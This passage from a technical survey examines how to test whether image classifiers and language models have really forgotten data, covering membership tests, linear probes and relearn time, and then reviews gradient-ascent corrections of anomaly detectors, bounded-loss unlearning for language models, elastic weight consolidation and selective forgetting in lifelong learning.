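Sun and colleagues object to membership tests for a different reason. The attacker's classifier learns to separate training images from unseen images, but forgotten images may resemble neither. If unlearning pushes the probability of the correct label down to 0.01, the attacker's classifier will classify the image as unseen, although a network that had never seen it might give 0.7. The researchers call this alignment bias and claim to prove that it is unavoidable. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the attacker's error, with an extra term for the mismatch. A higher limit allows more error but doesn't prove that any occurs, so the example supports their point better than the theorem does.

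Their alternative estimates where the forgotten images lie, as a group, between training images and unseen ones. As a simplified example, if a single feature averaged 10 on training images, 6 on unseen images and 7 on forgotten images, the forgotten group would have moved three quarters of the way from training to unseen, for a score of 75%. The real method compares whole distributions of features and needs about 20 images per class to be reliable.

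On CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, with three kinds of network, the preferred version of this test gave the following scores:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Retraining | 90–94% |
| SCRUB | 62–78% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 55–69% |
| "Fisher" | 33–45% |

SCRUB, a method from 2023, trains a network to match the original on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set. The Fisher variant performed worst, behind even plain fine-tuning, which Golatkar and colleagues had found to forget very little.

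This result would count heavily against Fisher forgetting if Sun and colleagues had certainly tested the same method. But they say only that theirs estimates the importance of each weight and then adjusts or perturbs the weights accordingly, and they don't cite Golatkar. The score also depends heavily on the amount of noise. With almost none, the forgotten images would stay among the training images and the score would be near zero. The result is a reason to doubt that a Fisher-based method forgets random subsets well by default, but it doesn't show how well the published procedure works at its best setting.

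### Probes of internal representations

Most of an image classifier's layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into one score per class. An unlearning method can suppress a class by changing only the last layer, much as the digit recogniser dropped its score for 9.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used linear probes in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* to examine the features before the last layer. They froze the features of an unlearned network and trained a new last layer on the full dataset, including the forgotten classes with their correct labels. If the probe recognises a forgotten class, the features still separate that class from the others. They tested random labels, a baseline in the 2019 paper, and several newer methods, but not Fisher forgetting. The newer methods included NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while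 training on the retain set, and SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

The table gives the probe's accuracy on test images of the forgotten classes. Without the probe, the models produced by the four unlearning methods correctly classified between 0% and 5.5% of these images.

| Network | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, ten classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
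|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 62.3% | 54.7% |

After unlearning with random labels, the CIFAR-10 network recognised none of the forgotten class, but it later recognised 92.5% of it, almost as much as before unlearning. This fits the 2019 finding that networks treated with random labels relearn quickly.

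The retrained network had never seen the class, yet a probe still recognised 77.4% of it. Features that a network learns from ships and birds also help it to tell airplanes apart. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that a network trained on the class. Only the excess over the retrained network's score is evidence of leftover information. On CIFAR-10, that excess was 15 points for random labels and zero for SCRUB. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was about 27 points for both. When Gao and colleagues removed a single class from CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the retrained network (85.2%) than on the original one (75.0%).

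They traced the effect to the last layer. In a fully trained network, the last layer's weights for a class point in the same direction as the average features of that class. After unlearning, this was still true of the retained classes, but the weights for the forgotten class pointed elsewhere. They then applied SCRUB to only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to zero, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.1%, slightly better than when SCRUB could change the whole network. The features were identical to those of the original network, so they had lost no information about the forgotten class.

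Gao and colleagues also propose a remedy, which ties the last layer to the average features of each class during unlearning. Combined with one existing method, it reduced the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31%, which they count as an improvement on retraining. That may be right if the aim is to make a network bad at a concept. But if the aim is to remove the influence of certain images, features much worse than the retrained network's also fail to meet the standard, since an observer could tell the two networks apart.

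A linear probe can miss information that a more complex classifier would find, so a failed probe doesn't show that the information is gone. Golatkar and colleagues found it hardest to make a network forget 100 particular images of a person while still recognising that person. A probe for classes can't reveal whether those images remain in the network.

These numbers don't indicate how well Fisher forgetting would work. It adds noise to the weights in all layers rather than just rotating the last one, but the features may well remain separable under that noise.

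### Relearning

Relearn time can reveal leftover information that other measurements miss. In the full CIFAR-10 experiment in *The Unseen Threat*, all networks were trained from scratch, so the retrained network was a clean control. The forget set was 2,000 airplane images. The NegGrad+ network came fairly close to the retrained network in its error on these images (14.0% against 9.5%) and in the share of them that the membership test classified as unseen (18.2% against 22.5%). But it relearned the images in one epoch, while the retrained network needed about 17.

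The two kinds of test gave conflicting results for SCRUB. The model had not relearned the images after 30 epochs, which suggests thorough forgetting, but the membership test classified only 7.1% of them as unseen, which suggests incomplete forgetting.

Fisher forgetting gave an even odder result in the small experiment with the whole airplane class. The scrubbed network still recognised 86% of the class but took 3.3 epochs to relearn it, while the retrained network recognised none of it and took one epoch. The researchers counted a class as relearned when its loss came within 5% of the original network's very low loss. A network with noisy weights may take a while to reach that level even if it has forgotten very little.

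Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, provide a clearer demonstration with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They trained it on a target task until it reached 91.7% accuracy, then scrubbed that ability with a squared-error loss while training on other data to keep the rest. This is not Fisher forgetting. They counted the updates that each version needed to recover the task:

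| Version of the model | Accuracy before relearning | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbed | 53.4% | 252 |
| Pre-trained, never trained on the target task | about 50% | 75 |
| Random starting weights | 50.0% | over 1,000 |

Comparing how fast the scrubbed model relearned the task with how fast random weights or the pre-trained model did is misleading, for the same reasons as with image networks. The scrubbed model relearned about four times as fast as random weights, but this could reflect general knowledge that random weights lack, rather than a lot of remaining information about the task. It took more than three times as long as the pre-trained model, which looks like more than complete forgetting, but scrubbing can slow all learning.

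The pre-trained model is the better control, but it isn't perfect either, because it was less accurate than the scrubbed model on the tasks both were meant to keep.

Rosati and colleagues also estimated how much a simple decoder could learn about the answers from each model's last layer. The estimate was 0.115 nats for the scrubbed model and 0.140 nats for the model with random weights. The scrubbed model relearned far faster, even though it had slightly less readable information. In one run, they rewrote the scrubbed model's weights in an equivalent form that gives exactly the same outputs, and the number of updates fell from 280 to 25.

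A model with two weights, a and b, can retain information that is absent from its output. Its output is a · b · x, and the correct output is x, where x is 1 or −1. When a = 0, the output is always zero and contains no information about the answer, whether b is 1 or 0. But if b is 1, a single gradient step of size 1 makes a equal to 1 and solves the task, whereas if b is 0, the gradient is zero and the model never learns.

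A model can also be slow to relearn information that its weights still preserve perfectly. For example, if a weight starts at zero and is trained for one step on a private label of 1 or −1, with a learning rate of 0.1, it moves to 0.1 or −0.1. Twenty further steps on examples with the label 0 shrink it to about 0.012 or −0.012. Relearning the label now takes almost as long as learning it from zero, but anyone who inspects the weight can read the label from its sign.

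Fast relearning is evidence of leftover information only if a matched retrained network relearns more slowly, and slow relearning doesn't prove that the information is gone. A matched network has the same architecture and pre-training as the network being tested, has trained for as long on the same retained data, and relearns with the same learning rate and batches. The relearning tests of 2019 mostly met this condition, since the retrained networks shared the original networks' pre-training. If the forgetting method adds noise, the matched network also needs the noise from S₀.

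A useful additional control for Fisher forgetting would be to time how quickly the scrubbed network learns new images that resemble the forgotten ones but were never in its training set. If it learns both sets equally slowly, the noise has probably damaged its ability to learn in general. If it learns the forgotten images faster than the new ones, and the retrained network shows no such difference, the scrubbed network has kept some information about them. The test also needs more than a few runs. In the small airplane experiment, the Fisher network's relearn time was 3.0 epochs with a standard deviation of 1.4, so three runs are too few to distinguish it from the retrained network's 3.3.

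## Unlearning by raising the loss on a wrongly accepted event

Scrubbing starts from examples a network trained on, while Du and colleagues start from an expert's report of a false negative. They raise the loss on that event until the detector flags it. Stopping at the right point is hard because the same update can also make the detector flag normal events.

### How the detector decides

Du and colleagues call detectors that train only on normal events "zero-positive" ("positive" means abnormal here, as in a medical test), though they allow for a few unnoticed anomalies in the training data. Such detectors are useful because labeled attacks are scarce and a detector that has learned what is normal can flag new kinds of attack. The detector gives each new event x a probability, Pr(x), and raises an alarm if this is below a threshold τ. The loss is −log Pr(x), so this is equivalent to raising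 an alarm when the loss exceeds a matching threshold, τ′.

For system logs, the detector is an LSTM (long short-term memory network) that reads recent entries and assigns a probability to every possible next entry. In one of the paper's examples, the network reads C, A, B, C and gives D a probability of 80% and A 20%. With a threshold of 0.1%, it would accept D or A as the next entry, but B would raise an alarm.

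In the earlier text-editor example, the detector was trained on ssh → program → exit → CPU-high and on the same sequence with a game in place of the program. When it then processes ssh → notepad → exit → CPU-high, it might give CPU-high a probability of 60%, which is 600 times the threshold, so it raises no alarm. A detector trained only on the first sequence may instead generalise too little and flag the harmless game, which is a false positive.

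Two other versions use a prediction error instead of a probability. For measurements such as network traffic, an LSTM predicts the next value, and the detector raises an alarm if the actual value is too far from the prediction. For events whose order doesn't matter, such as card payments by different people, Du and colleagues use an autoencoder, which compresses an event's features through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct them. It learns to reconstruct normal events well, so a large error suggests an anomaly. In both versions, the loss is the squared error.

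### Reversing the gradient

False positives need no new method. The operator trains the detector on the event as on any other normal event, which lowers its loss. For a false negative, Du and colleagues reverse the sign of the update:

w_new = w_old + η · l · ∇L(x)

Here l is +1 for a false negative and −1 for a false positive. The rule uses only the gradient that ordinary training computes, so it works with any detector trained by gradient descent.

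A model with two weights, a and b, shows how gradient ascent works and how it can go wrong. Suppose the model's score for CPU-high is a after notepad and a + b after program, and the logistic curve turns scores into probabilities. Both weights start at 3, so CPU-high has a probability of 95% after notepad and 99.8% after program. The threshold of 0.1% corresponds to a score of −6.9. Gradient ascent on the notepad event lowers a and leaves b alone:

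| Weight a | CPU-high after notepad | CPU-high after program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95%, accepted | 99.8%, accepted |
| −8 | 0.03%, flagged | 0.7%, accepted |
| −10 | 0.005%, flagged | 0.09%, flagged |

The correction has worked once a reaches −8, but nothing in the update rule stops it there, and by −10 it has caused a false alarm. The loss keeps rising as the probability approaches zero, so gradient ascent never reaches an end point. The steps also get longer, because the size of the gradient is one minus the probability, which grows from about 0.05 at the start to almost 1 by the time the detector flags the event. In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the model improves. Squared error makes the problem worse, because its gradient grows in proportion to the error, without limit.

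Du and colleagues call this problem exploding loss. Training on normal events at the same time doesn't necessarily prevent it. Suppose the optimiser minimises the sum of the losses on two normal events minus the loss on the abnormal one. If both normal losses rise by 5 and the abnormal one rises by 20, the total falls by 10, even though the detector has become worse at recognising normal events.

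### A bound, a small step and an early stop

To remove the incentive to go on forever, Du and colleagues replace the objective for each event with

ReLU(BND − l · L(x))

ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise, and BND is the loss bound, which the operator chooses. For a false negative, the expression is ReLU(BND − L(x)), and minimising it raises the loss until it reaches BND, where the expression and its gradient become zero. For a false positive, the expression is ReLU(BND + L(x)). This sum is always positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged, and minimising it lowers the loss, as in ordinary training.

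Du and colleagues recommend setting BND somewhat higher than the alarm threshold τ′, and found that twice τ′ worked well. If BND equals τ′, the optimiser may settle just short of it, because it balances this term against others, and the event would still be accepted.

That rule isn't safe for every model. In the two-weight example, τ′ is 6.9. With a bound of 8, *a* stops near −8, where the detector gets both events right. With a bound of 13.8, *a* would stop near −13.8, where the detector also flags the program. The bound limits the loss on the reported event, but the effect on other events depends on how many weights they share with that event.

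A single large update can also push the loss far beyond the bound, since the gradient becomes zero only after the loss has passed BND. Du and colleagues therefore use about 1% of the original learning rate, check the loss after each update, and stop as soon as it exceeds the bound. They also penalise changes to weights that matter for a small memory set of stored examples.

### What happens with other settings

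Du and colleagues tested these choices on logs from the Hadoop file system (HDFS), which 203 Amazon machines produced over 48 hours. The detector trained on 4,855 normal sessions. The test data contained 553,366 normal and 16,838 abnormal sessions. The detector flagged any session with at least one flagged entry.

To isolate the effect of the bound, the researchers corrected only false negatives. The threshold was 10⁻⁵.

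| Loss bound | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 922 | 877 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 855 |
| 8 | 114 | 1,257 |
| 10 | 8 | 2,593 |
| 12 | 0 | 2,616 |
| 15 | 0 | 39,828 |

A bound of 5 did not help. Raising it to 8 removed most of the missed anomalies and added only 380 false alarms compared with no updates. Raising it again to 10 removed another 106 misses but added 1,336 false alarms. Going from 12 to 15 added more than 37,000 false alarms with no benefit. Over the 48 hours, a bound of 10 would average about 54 false alarms an hour, and a bound of 15 about 830.

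The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm, but base 10 fits these results best. In base 10, the threshold of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a loss of 5, so the bound that failed was equal to the threshold, and the recommended bound of 10 is twice the threshold. With natural logarithms, the threshold would be a loss of 11.5, and a bound of 8 should have left most of the events undetected.

The zeros in the table mean that the researchers must have counted these errors after the updates, because a detector that never missed an anomaly in a live stream would never have been corrected. The counts therefore include events that the researchers had already used to correct the detector.

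The learning rate mattered even more. The detector had trained at a rate of 0.1. In this test, the researchers used a threshold of 10⁻⁴ and again corrected only false negatives.

| Learning rate for unlearning | False negatives | False positives | Updates per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 575 | 1,268 | – |
| 0.0002 | 12 | 3,061 | 1.75 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 3,427 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 449,525 | 1 |
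| 0.1 | 1 | 552,654 | 1 |

At the original learning rate, the detector flagged 99.9% of the normal sessions. At the two highest rates, each correction took a single update, so checking the loss afterwards came too late. Adam and RMSProp, two optimisers that rescale the gradient automatically, didn't solve the problem. At their usual learning rate of 0.001, both also produced 552,654 false positives. Adam at 1% of that rate produced 2,841.

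Correcting only false positives has the opposite effect. In a test with a threshold of 10⁻³ and a learning rate of 0.001, false positives fell from 2,692 to 140, but false negatives rose from 430 to 2,015. Correcting only one kind of error therefore makes the detector more prone to the other. Du and colleagues consider extra false positives acceptable if the detector catches more anomalies, because an administrator can check an alarm and feed it back as a correction, while a missed attack may stay hidden until it does serious damage.

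### Corrections in a live stream

The main experiments simulated a stream of events and used both kinds of correction. The detector classified each event as it arrived, and the researchers updated it immediately after each error. The resulting error counts are more informative than those for the loss bound because the detector classified every event before its correct label was used. Each cell shows the number of errors without and with updates.

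| Data | Threshold | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS logs | 10⁻⁵ | 877 → 217 | 922 → 216 |
| HDFS logs | 10⁻⁴ | 1,268 → 362 | 575 → 151 |
| HDFS logs | 10⁻³ | 2,692 → 610 | 430 → 122 |
| Yahoo traffic | 0.1 | 538 → 200 | 5 → 7 |
| Yahoo traffic | 0.2 | 180 → 111 | 9 → 8 |
| Yahoo traffic | 0.3 | 63 → 43 | 10 → 8 |
| Card payments | 0.3 | 56,800 → 71 | 1 → 20 |
| Card payments | 0.6 | 1 → 27 | 96 → 20 |
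| Card payments | 1 | 1 → 32 | 98 → 20 |

On the HDFS logs, both kinds of error fell by 71% to 77% at every threshold. The method can therefore reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, at least when later events resemble the corrected ones.

The results on Yahoo's network traffic were much weaker. The test data had only 13 anomalies, and at the lowest threshold the updated detector missed seven instead of five. Du and colleagues explain that the missed anomalies were of different types, some during an upward trend and others during a downward one, so correcting one didn't help with the next. New kinds of attack on a computer system could cause the same difficulty.

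The card data contained 387 frauds, and the effect of the updates depended heavily on the initial threshold. At 0.3, the original detector flagged a quarter of all normal payments. The updates removed nearly all of these false alarms, but the detector then missed 20 frauds instead of one. At 0.6, the updated detector caught 76 more frauds than the original with only 26 more false alarms, which is a good exchange. With updates, the detector missed 20 frauds at all three thresholds, so the corrections seem to compensate for a badly chosen threshold.

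Du and colleagues also compared their method with DenStream, a clustering method for data streams, on images of genuine and forged banknotes. They report a better score for their own method, but their figures can't all be right, because they include 610 false positives for DenStream among 586 genuine notes.

### The comparison with retraining

An operator could also retrain the detector from the start with the newly labeled events. Du and colleagues did this once, at the end of the HDFS stream, and tested the result on the whole test set:

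| Detector | False positives | False negatives | F1 score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 877 | 922 | 0.947 | – |
| Retrained | 21 | 2,236 | 0.928 | 1,736 seconds |
| Updated by unlearning | 157 | 32 | 0.994 | 1.12 seconds per update |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies the detector catches. By this measure, retraining was worse than doing nothing, but the comparison wasn't fair. A zero-positive detector can train only on normal events, so the researchers added the false positives to its training data and left out the anomalies. Retraining therefore had the same effect as correcting only false positives. The result shows that labels for anomalies are useful, but not that small updates are better than retraining with the same labels. A fairer test would have retrained the detector with the bounded loss on the reported anomalies.

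The times also measure different things. The 29 minutes for retraining covers the whole process, while 1.12 seconds is the average for a single update. At this threshold, the detector made 433 errors in the stream. If each needed one such update, the updates would take about eight minutes in total, less than retraining once. Retraining after every error would take almost nine days, so small updates are much faster if the operator wants to use each correction immediately.

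The test set also included the events that the researchers had used for the corrections. The detector missed 216 anomalies in the stream, where each event was new to it, and 32 in the final test. The difference probably comes largely from testing it on events it had already learned. The same problem affects a graph of the detector's progress, in which total errors fall to 443 after ten hours of corrections and to 189 after 48. The researchers also chose the original detector by its results on the test data, which an operator could not do in advance.

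A later experiment with image-based detectors shows how misleading such a test can be. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) split the test images into one group for corrections and another only for scoring. In six of 15 product categories, the corrections improved the score on the first group but not on the second. For images of metal grids, the second score fell from 0.87 to 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

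### An expert who notices everything

The simulated expert reports every error immediately and never makes a mistake. This is plausible for false positives, because someone has to look at each alarm anyway. But to find every false negative, the expert would have to check every event the detector accepted, and in the HDFS data about three sessions arrived every second. Du and colleagues write that manual inspection is costly and that labels must be few, so their experiments probably overstate how much a real operator would gain.

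When an expert labels a whole session of log entries abnormal, the label doesn't identify which entry should have had a low probability. Raising the loss on the wrong one could teach the detector to flag a normal entry.

Wrong labels could also do harm, since a single report changes the weights. Du and colleagues think deliberate sabotage is unlikely because the labels come from the people who rely on the detector, but those people could still mislabel an event by accident.

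### Longer tests and other ways to correct a detector

Han, Wang and colleagues criticised two days of logs as too short to show how a detector copes when normal behaviour changes. Their paper, *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (2023), introduces a competing method, OWAD. In their logs from devices in a Chinese power grid, one detector that received no updates went from 45 false positives in the first week to 1,678 in week 18.

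Han and colleagues ran Du's method on 214 days of logs from a supercomputer, with one round of updates and labels for 30% of a sample. In the first test period, it reduced false negatives from 135 to 105 but raised false positives from 2,404 to 3,350. Its F-score was lower than the original detector's in all three reported periods (0.68 against 0.74, 0.59 against 0.66, and 0.39 against 0.42). OWAD scored 0.82, 0.72 and 0.65.

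OWAD first tests whether the distribution of the detector's outputs has changed, then has an expert label the events that best represent the new distribution. During the update, it gives less weight to old examples that are no longer typical. According to Han and colleagues, Du's method corrects individual errors without learning the new pattern as a whole, and it protects outdated knowledge along with what is still valid. Their test differed from the setting Du's method was designed for, in which corrections arrive continuously. When Han and colleagues gave Du's method the events that OWAD had selected, its F-score rose from 0.76 to 0.83 in the first period of another test.

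Research on lifelong anomaly detection grew slowly after 2019. In *Lifelong Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2023), Faber, Corizzo and colleagues still found few published methods and no established way to test them. Naive updating works badly. *METANOIA* (2025) describes a lifelong intrusion detection system. Without the system's safeguards, continued training produced an average of 340 false positives, and fewer than 2% of alarms were correct. The safeguards are partly meant to stop the system from learning an attack as normal behaviour, which would cause false negatives.

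Some recent image-based detectors keep the network's weights fixed and store the features of normal images in a memory bank. They flag an image if part of it is too far from everything in the bank. Abbas and colleagues correct a false positive by adding the image's features to the bank, and a false negative by deleting the five stored entries nearest to the image's most unusual part. With only ten normal images per product to start from, simulated corrections significantly improved performance in 12 of 15 categories. All of the gain came from correcting false positives, and the deletions had almost no effect. One reason is that the part of the image that guides the deletion is often not the part that determined its score. Editing the memory therefore makes it easy to teach a detector that something is normal, but does not solve the harder problem that Du and colleagues took on, which is teaching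 it that something is abnormal.

Weatherly and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, compared three dedicated methods for industrial images with ordinary detectors that also rehearse stored examples. The dedicated methods were more complicated but not consistently better. *Don't Break the Boundary* (2026) argues that existing unlearning methods are designed for classifiers and don't preserve the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that a detector needs. Du and colleagues designed their method for detectors, but their own results with high bounds and learning rates show how easily an update can destroy that boundary.

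### The same problem in language models

Gradient ascent later became a common way to make language models unlearn text. It has the same defect there, because a language model's loss is also the negative log-probability of what it should predict and can rise without limit. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that a model can make a word less probable by lowering that word's score or by raising the scores of other words. Either change can also affect the model's answers to unrelated questions.

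In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model that has learned about 200 fictitious authors has to forget some of them. The model at first became more like a retrained one, but then its general abilities fell to zero and it produced gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. When it had to forget 1% of the authors, the best result came at the sixth update. The right stopping point varied between tasks without a clear pattern. A language model has no obvious equivalent of a detector's alarm threshold, which indicates when to stop.

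Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the updates weaker as forgetting proceeds. Let p be the current probability of the unwanted answer and p₀ its probability before unlearning. NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent update by

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

where β is a positive constant. With β = 1, the factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the probability has fallen to a tenth, and 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights a distance proportional to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. On the task of forgetting 10% of the authors, NPO combined with training on the retain set was the only method that came close to the retrained model while keeping most of the model's general abilities.

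NPO slows the movement but doesn't set an end point. *Unlearners Can Lie* groups it with gradient ascent as a cause of uncontrolled optimisation. That seems too harsh, because NPO's loss has a lower limit, although the probability can keep falling. Few researchers still defend plain gradient ascent. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) excludes it from a comparison of 14 methods because it never converges. In that paper's test, the loss on retained text exploded within tens of steps.

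Other recent methods do set an end point, as Du and colleagues did. *BLADE* (2026) raises the entropy of the model's next-word predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, and the gradient becomes exactly zero once the entropy reaches a chosen fraction of its maximum. Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, uses a smooth version of the ReLU:

h(a − L) = t · log(1 + e^((a − L)/t))

Here L is the loss on a text the model should forget, a is the target, and t controls how gradually the pressure to raise L fades. As t approaches zero, the formula becomes ReLU(a − L), the same expression that Du and colleagues use for a false negative, with a in place of BND. The two were probably invented independently. Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from direct preference optimization, a method for training models on human preferences, and Yao presents H2DF as a development of such language-model methods.

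Du and colleagues set the target loss high enough to trigger an alarm, whereas Yao estimates it from the model's loss on similar texts that it never trained on. Yao's approach is closer to the aim of matching a retrained model, although Yao says that reaching the target doesn't prove that the forgotten text no longer influences the model.

A bound on the loss doesn't prevent all the damage in language models either. In a test with news articles, Yao's method raised the average loss on retained articles from 0.76 to 1.67, while gradient ascent raised it to 2.02. An optional second term pulls the loss back down if it rises too far. In a validation sample, adding this term reduced the share of forgotten articles above the target range after 50 updates from 80% to 56%. An article's loss can overshoot even though the pressure to raise it fades once it reaches the target, because updates for other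 articles keep changing the shared weights. With a different random seed, 93% of the articles were still below the range after 50 updates, so stopping after a fixed number of steps was also unreliable.

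## Protecting old knowledge and deleting on request in lifelong learning

Any update that corrects or deletes one thing a network has learned can damage the rest. Du and colleagues limit this damage with a penalty based on elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which keeps the weights that matter to old data nearly unchanged.

### Elastic weight consolidation

A large network has many weight settings that solve an old task equally well, so there is probably one nearby that also solves a new task. To find it, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, minimise

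L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and Fᵢ is that weight's Fisher information on the old data. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with the stiffest springs on the weights that matter most to the old task.

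Suppose the loss 50a² + 0.5b² from the introduction to curvature belongs to an old task that the network has learned perfectly, with both weights at zero. The importance is 100 for a and 1 for b. The new task requires a + b = 2. Ordinary gradient descent moves both weights to 1, which raises the old loss to 50.5. The pair that meets the requirement with the smallest EWC penalty is about a = 0.02 and b = 1.98, where the old loss is 1.98. A uniform penalty, which treats both weights alike, could keep the old loss that low only by stopping both weights at about 0.2, a fifth of the way to the new task's target.

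Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a network on handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Plain training destroyed performance on the first task, a uniform penalty left the network too little freedom to learn the second, and with EWC it learned both. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn. Without EWC, its total score stayed below 1 on a scale where 10 means human level at every game. With EWC, it learned several games but did not score as well as ten separate networks. EWC stores two extra numbers per weight, the old value and the importance.

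Even a crude estimate of each weight's importance helps. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) split CIFAR-10 into five tasks and compared several ways of computing importance. Average accuracy was 69.5% without EWC and 84.9% with the exact calculation, which averages over every label the network might give. The "empirical" version, which uses only each image's correct label, reached 83.3%.

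### The penalty in the anomaly detector

Du and colleagues add a similar term to their bounded loss:

ReLU(BND − l · L(x)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ mᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

The importance mᵢ is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to weight i, averaged over the memory set. This set contains every event the expert has labeled so far and a random sample of the validation data, which the detector did not train on.

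Like the empirical Fisher information, mᵢ uses only the observed outcome instead of averaging over possible outcomes, which makes corrected anomalies count far more. In the one-weight logistic model, an event with a probability of 99% has a squared gradient of 0.0001, while an anomaly that a correction has pushed down to 0.001% has one of almost 1, so the anomaly counts about 10,000 times as much. With the exact Fisher information, p(1 − p), the ordinary event would count about 1,000 times as much as the anomaly. The cruder formula may suit this purpose better, since it protects the weights on which past corrections depend.

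Du and colleagues tested the penalty on the HDFS logs at a threshold of 10⁻⁵:

| Penalty | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 877 | 922 |
| Uniform | 162 | 782 |
| Weighted, validation data only | 378 | 732 |
| Weighted, past corrections only | 331 | 149 |
| Weighted, both | 157 | 32 |

They report that the uniform penalty kept the detector from unlearning false negatives whatever value of λ they chose. But with only validation data in the memory set, the weighted penalty led to more total errors than the uniform one (1,110 against 944). The large improvement came from adding past corrections to the memory set. This test set includes the corrected events, so part of that improvement comes from later updates no longer undoing earlier corrections.

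A check on the original training data avoids this problem, because all 4,855 sessions are normal and none is a correction. At a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the original detector flagged four of them. After all the updates, it flagged 37 with the penalty and 3,026, or 62%, without it. The difference was smaller at the stricter threshold of 10⁻⁵, where it flagged 4 with the penalty and 16 without it.

A penalty that is too strong blocks the corrections. On the card payments, raising λ from 0 to 50,000 reduced false positives from 162 to 95 and barely changed false negatives, which went from 44 to 43. At 500,000, the detector had 32 false positives and 79 false negatives, close to the original detector's 22 and 90.

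The paper calls wᵢ* the weight's "old value" but doesn't make clear when that value was taken. It could be the value just before each correction, but then the penalty would have no effect on the first step, because its slope is zero at wᵢ*. In the learning-rate tests, the detector needed fewer than two steps per missed anomaly on average. The large effects above suggest that corrections took more steps in the tests that produced them, or that wᵢ* stayed at an earlier value.

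### Restraining weights or adding noise

Where EWC restrains the weights that matter to the data worth keeping, Fisher forgetting adds most of its noise to the others.

Three years before *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Kirkpatrick and colleagues used noise scaled by the Fisher information, but only to test their estimate of each weight's importance. They trained a network on the Atari game Breakout and added noise to its weights. Noise with a variance inversely proportional to the Fisher information, F, did less damage than equal noise on every weight. The standard deviation of this noise is proportional to F^(−1/2), so it varies more from weight to weight than that of the F^(−1/4) noise Golatkar and colleagues derived.

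In the same experiment, noise restricted to directions with zero Fisher information should have been harmless, but it lowered the score as much as the inverse-Fisher noise did. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. Learning a new task with EWC can therefore damage an old one by changing weights that seemed unimportant. This problem may also help to explain why networks scrubbed by Fisher forgetting made errors on so many retained images.

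Making a network resist accidental forgetting can also make it harder to delete data on request. EWC keeps weights close to the values learned from old data, including data that somebody may later ask to delete. A lifelong learner that accepts deletion requests therefore needs some way to distinguish the knowledge it should keep from the data it should delete.

### Letting chosen classes fade

One way to delete data on request is to stop protecting it and let catastrophic forgetting erase what the network learned from it. *Learning with Selective Forgetting* (Shibata, Irie and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face recognition system at an office entrance, which no longer needs to recognise staff who have moved to another department. The network has to forget those people while it learns new ones, without access to the old photographs.

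Their method gives each class a "mnemonic code", a picture made of randomly colored squares. During training, the network sees the normal images and also copies that blend each image with its class's code:

blended image = r · image + (1 − r) · code

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The network thus learns to associate the code with the class. Afterwards, the operator deletes the images and keeps the codes. When the next task arrives, the network rehearses the codes of the classes it should keep. The operator discards the other codes, and training on the new task gradually overwrites those classes. The method also uses EWC, with the Fisher information computed only on the classes to keep, and a penalty on changes in the network's outputs for those classes.

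On CIFAR-100, divided into five tasks of 20 classes, the network had to forget 30% of the classes in each task:

| Method | Accuracy on kept classes | Drop in accuracy on deleted classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 39.7% | 74.6 points |
| The two penalties without codes | 81.2% | 58.0 points |
| The two penalties with codes | 75.3% | 84.4 points |

The codes made forgetting more selective, but Shibata and colleagues count a deleted class as forgotten when the network mislabels it. A network retrained without the class would also mislabel it, but might differ from theirs in confidence, features or relearn time, which they didn't compare. Their method changes the weights, which may remove some of the class's influence, but only as a side effect of training on something else. It also can't carry out a deletion request until the next round of training.

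The codes require storing only 3,072 numbers per class for CIFAR-100. The EWC penalty needs much more space because it stores a separate set of Fisher information for each previous task, and each set is about as large as the network.

### Giving deletable tasks their own network

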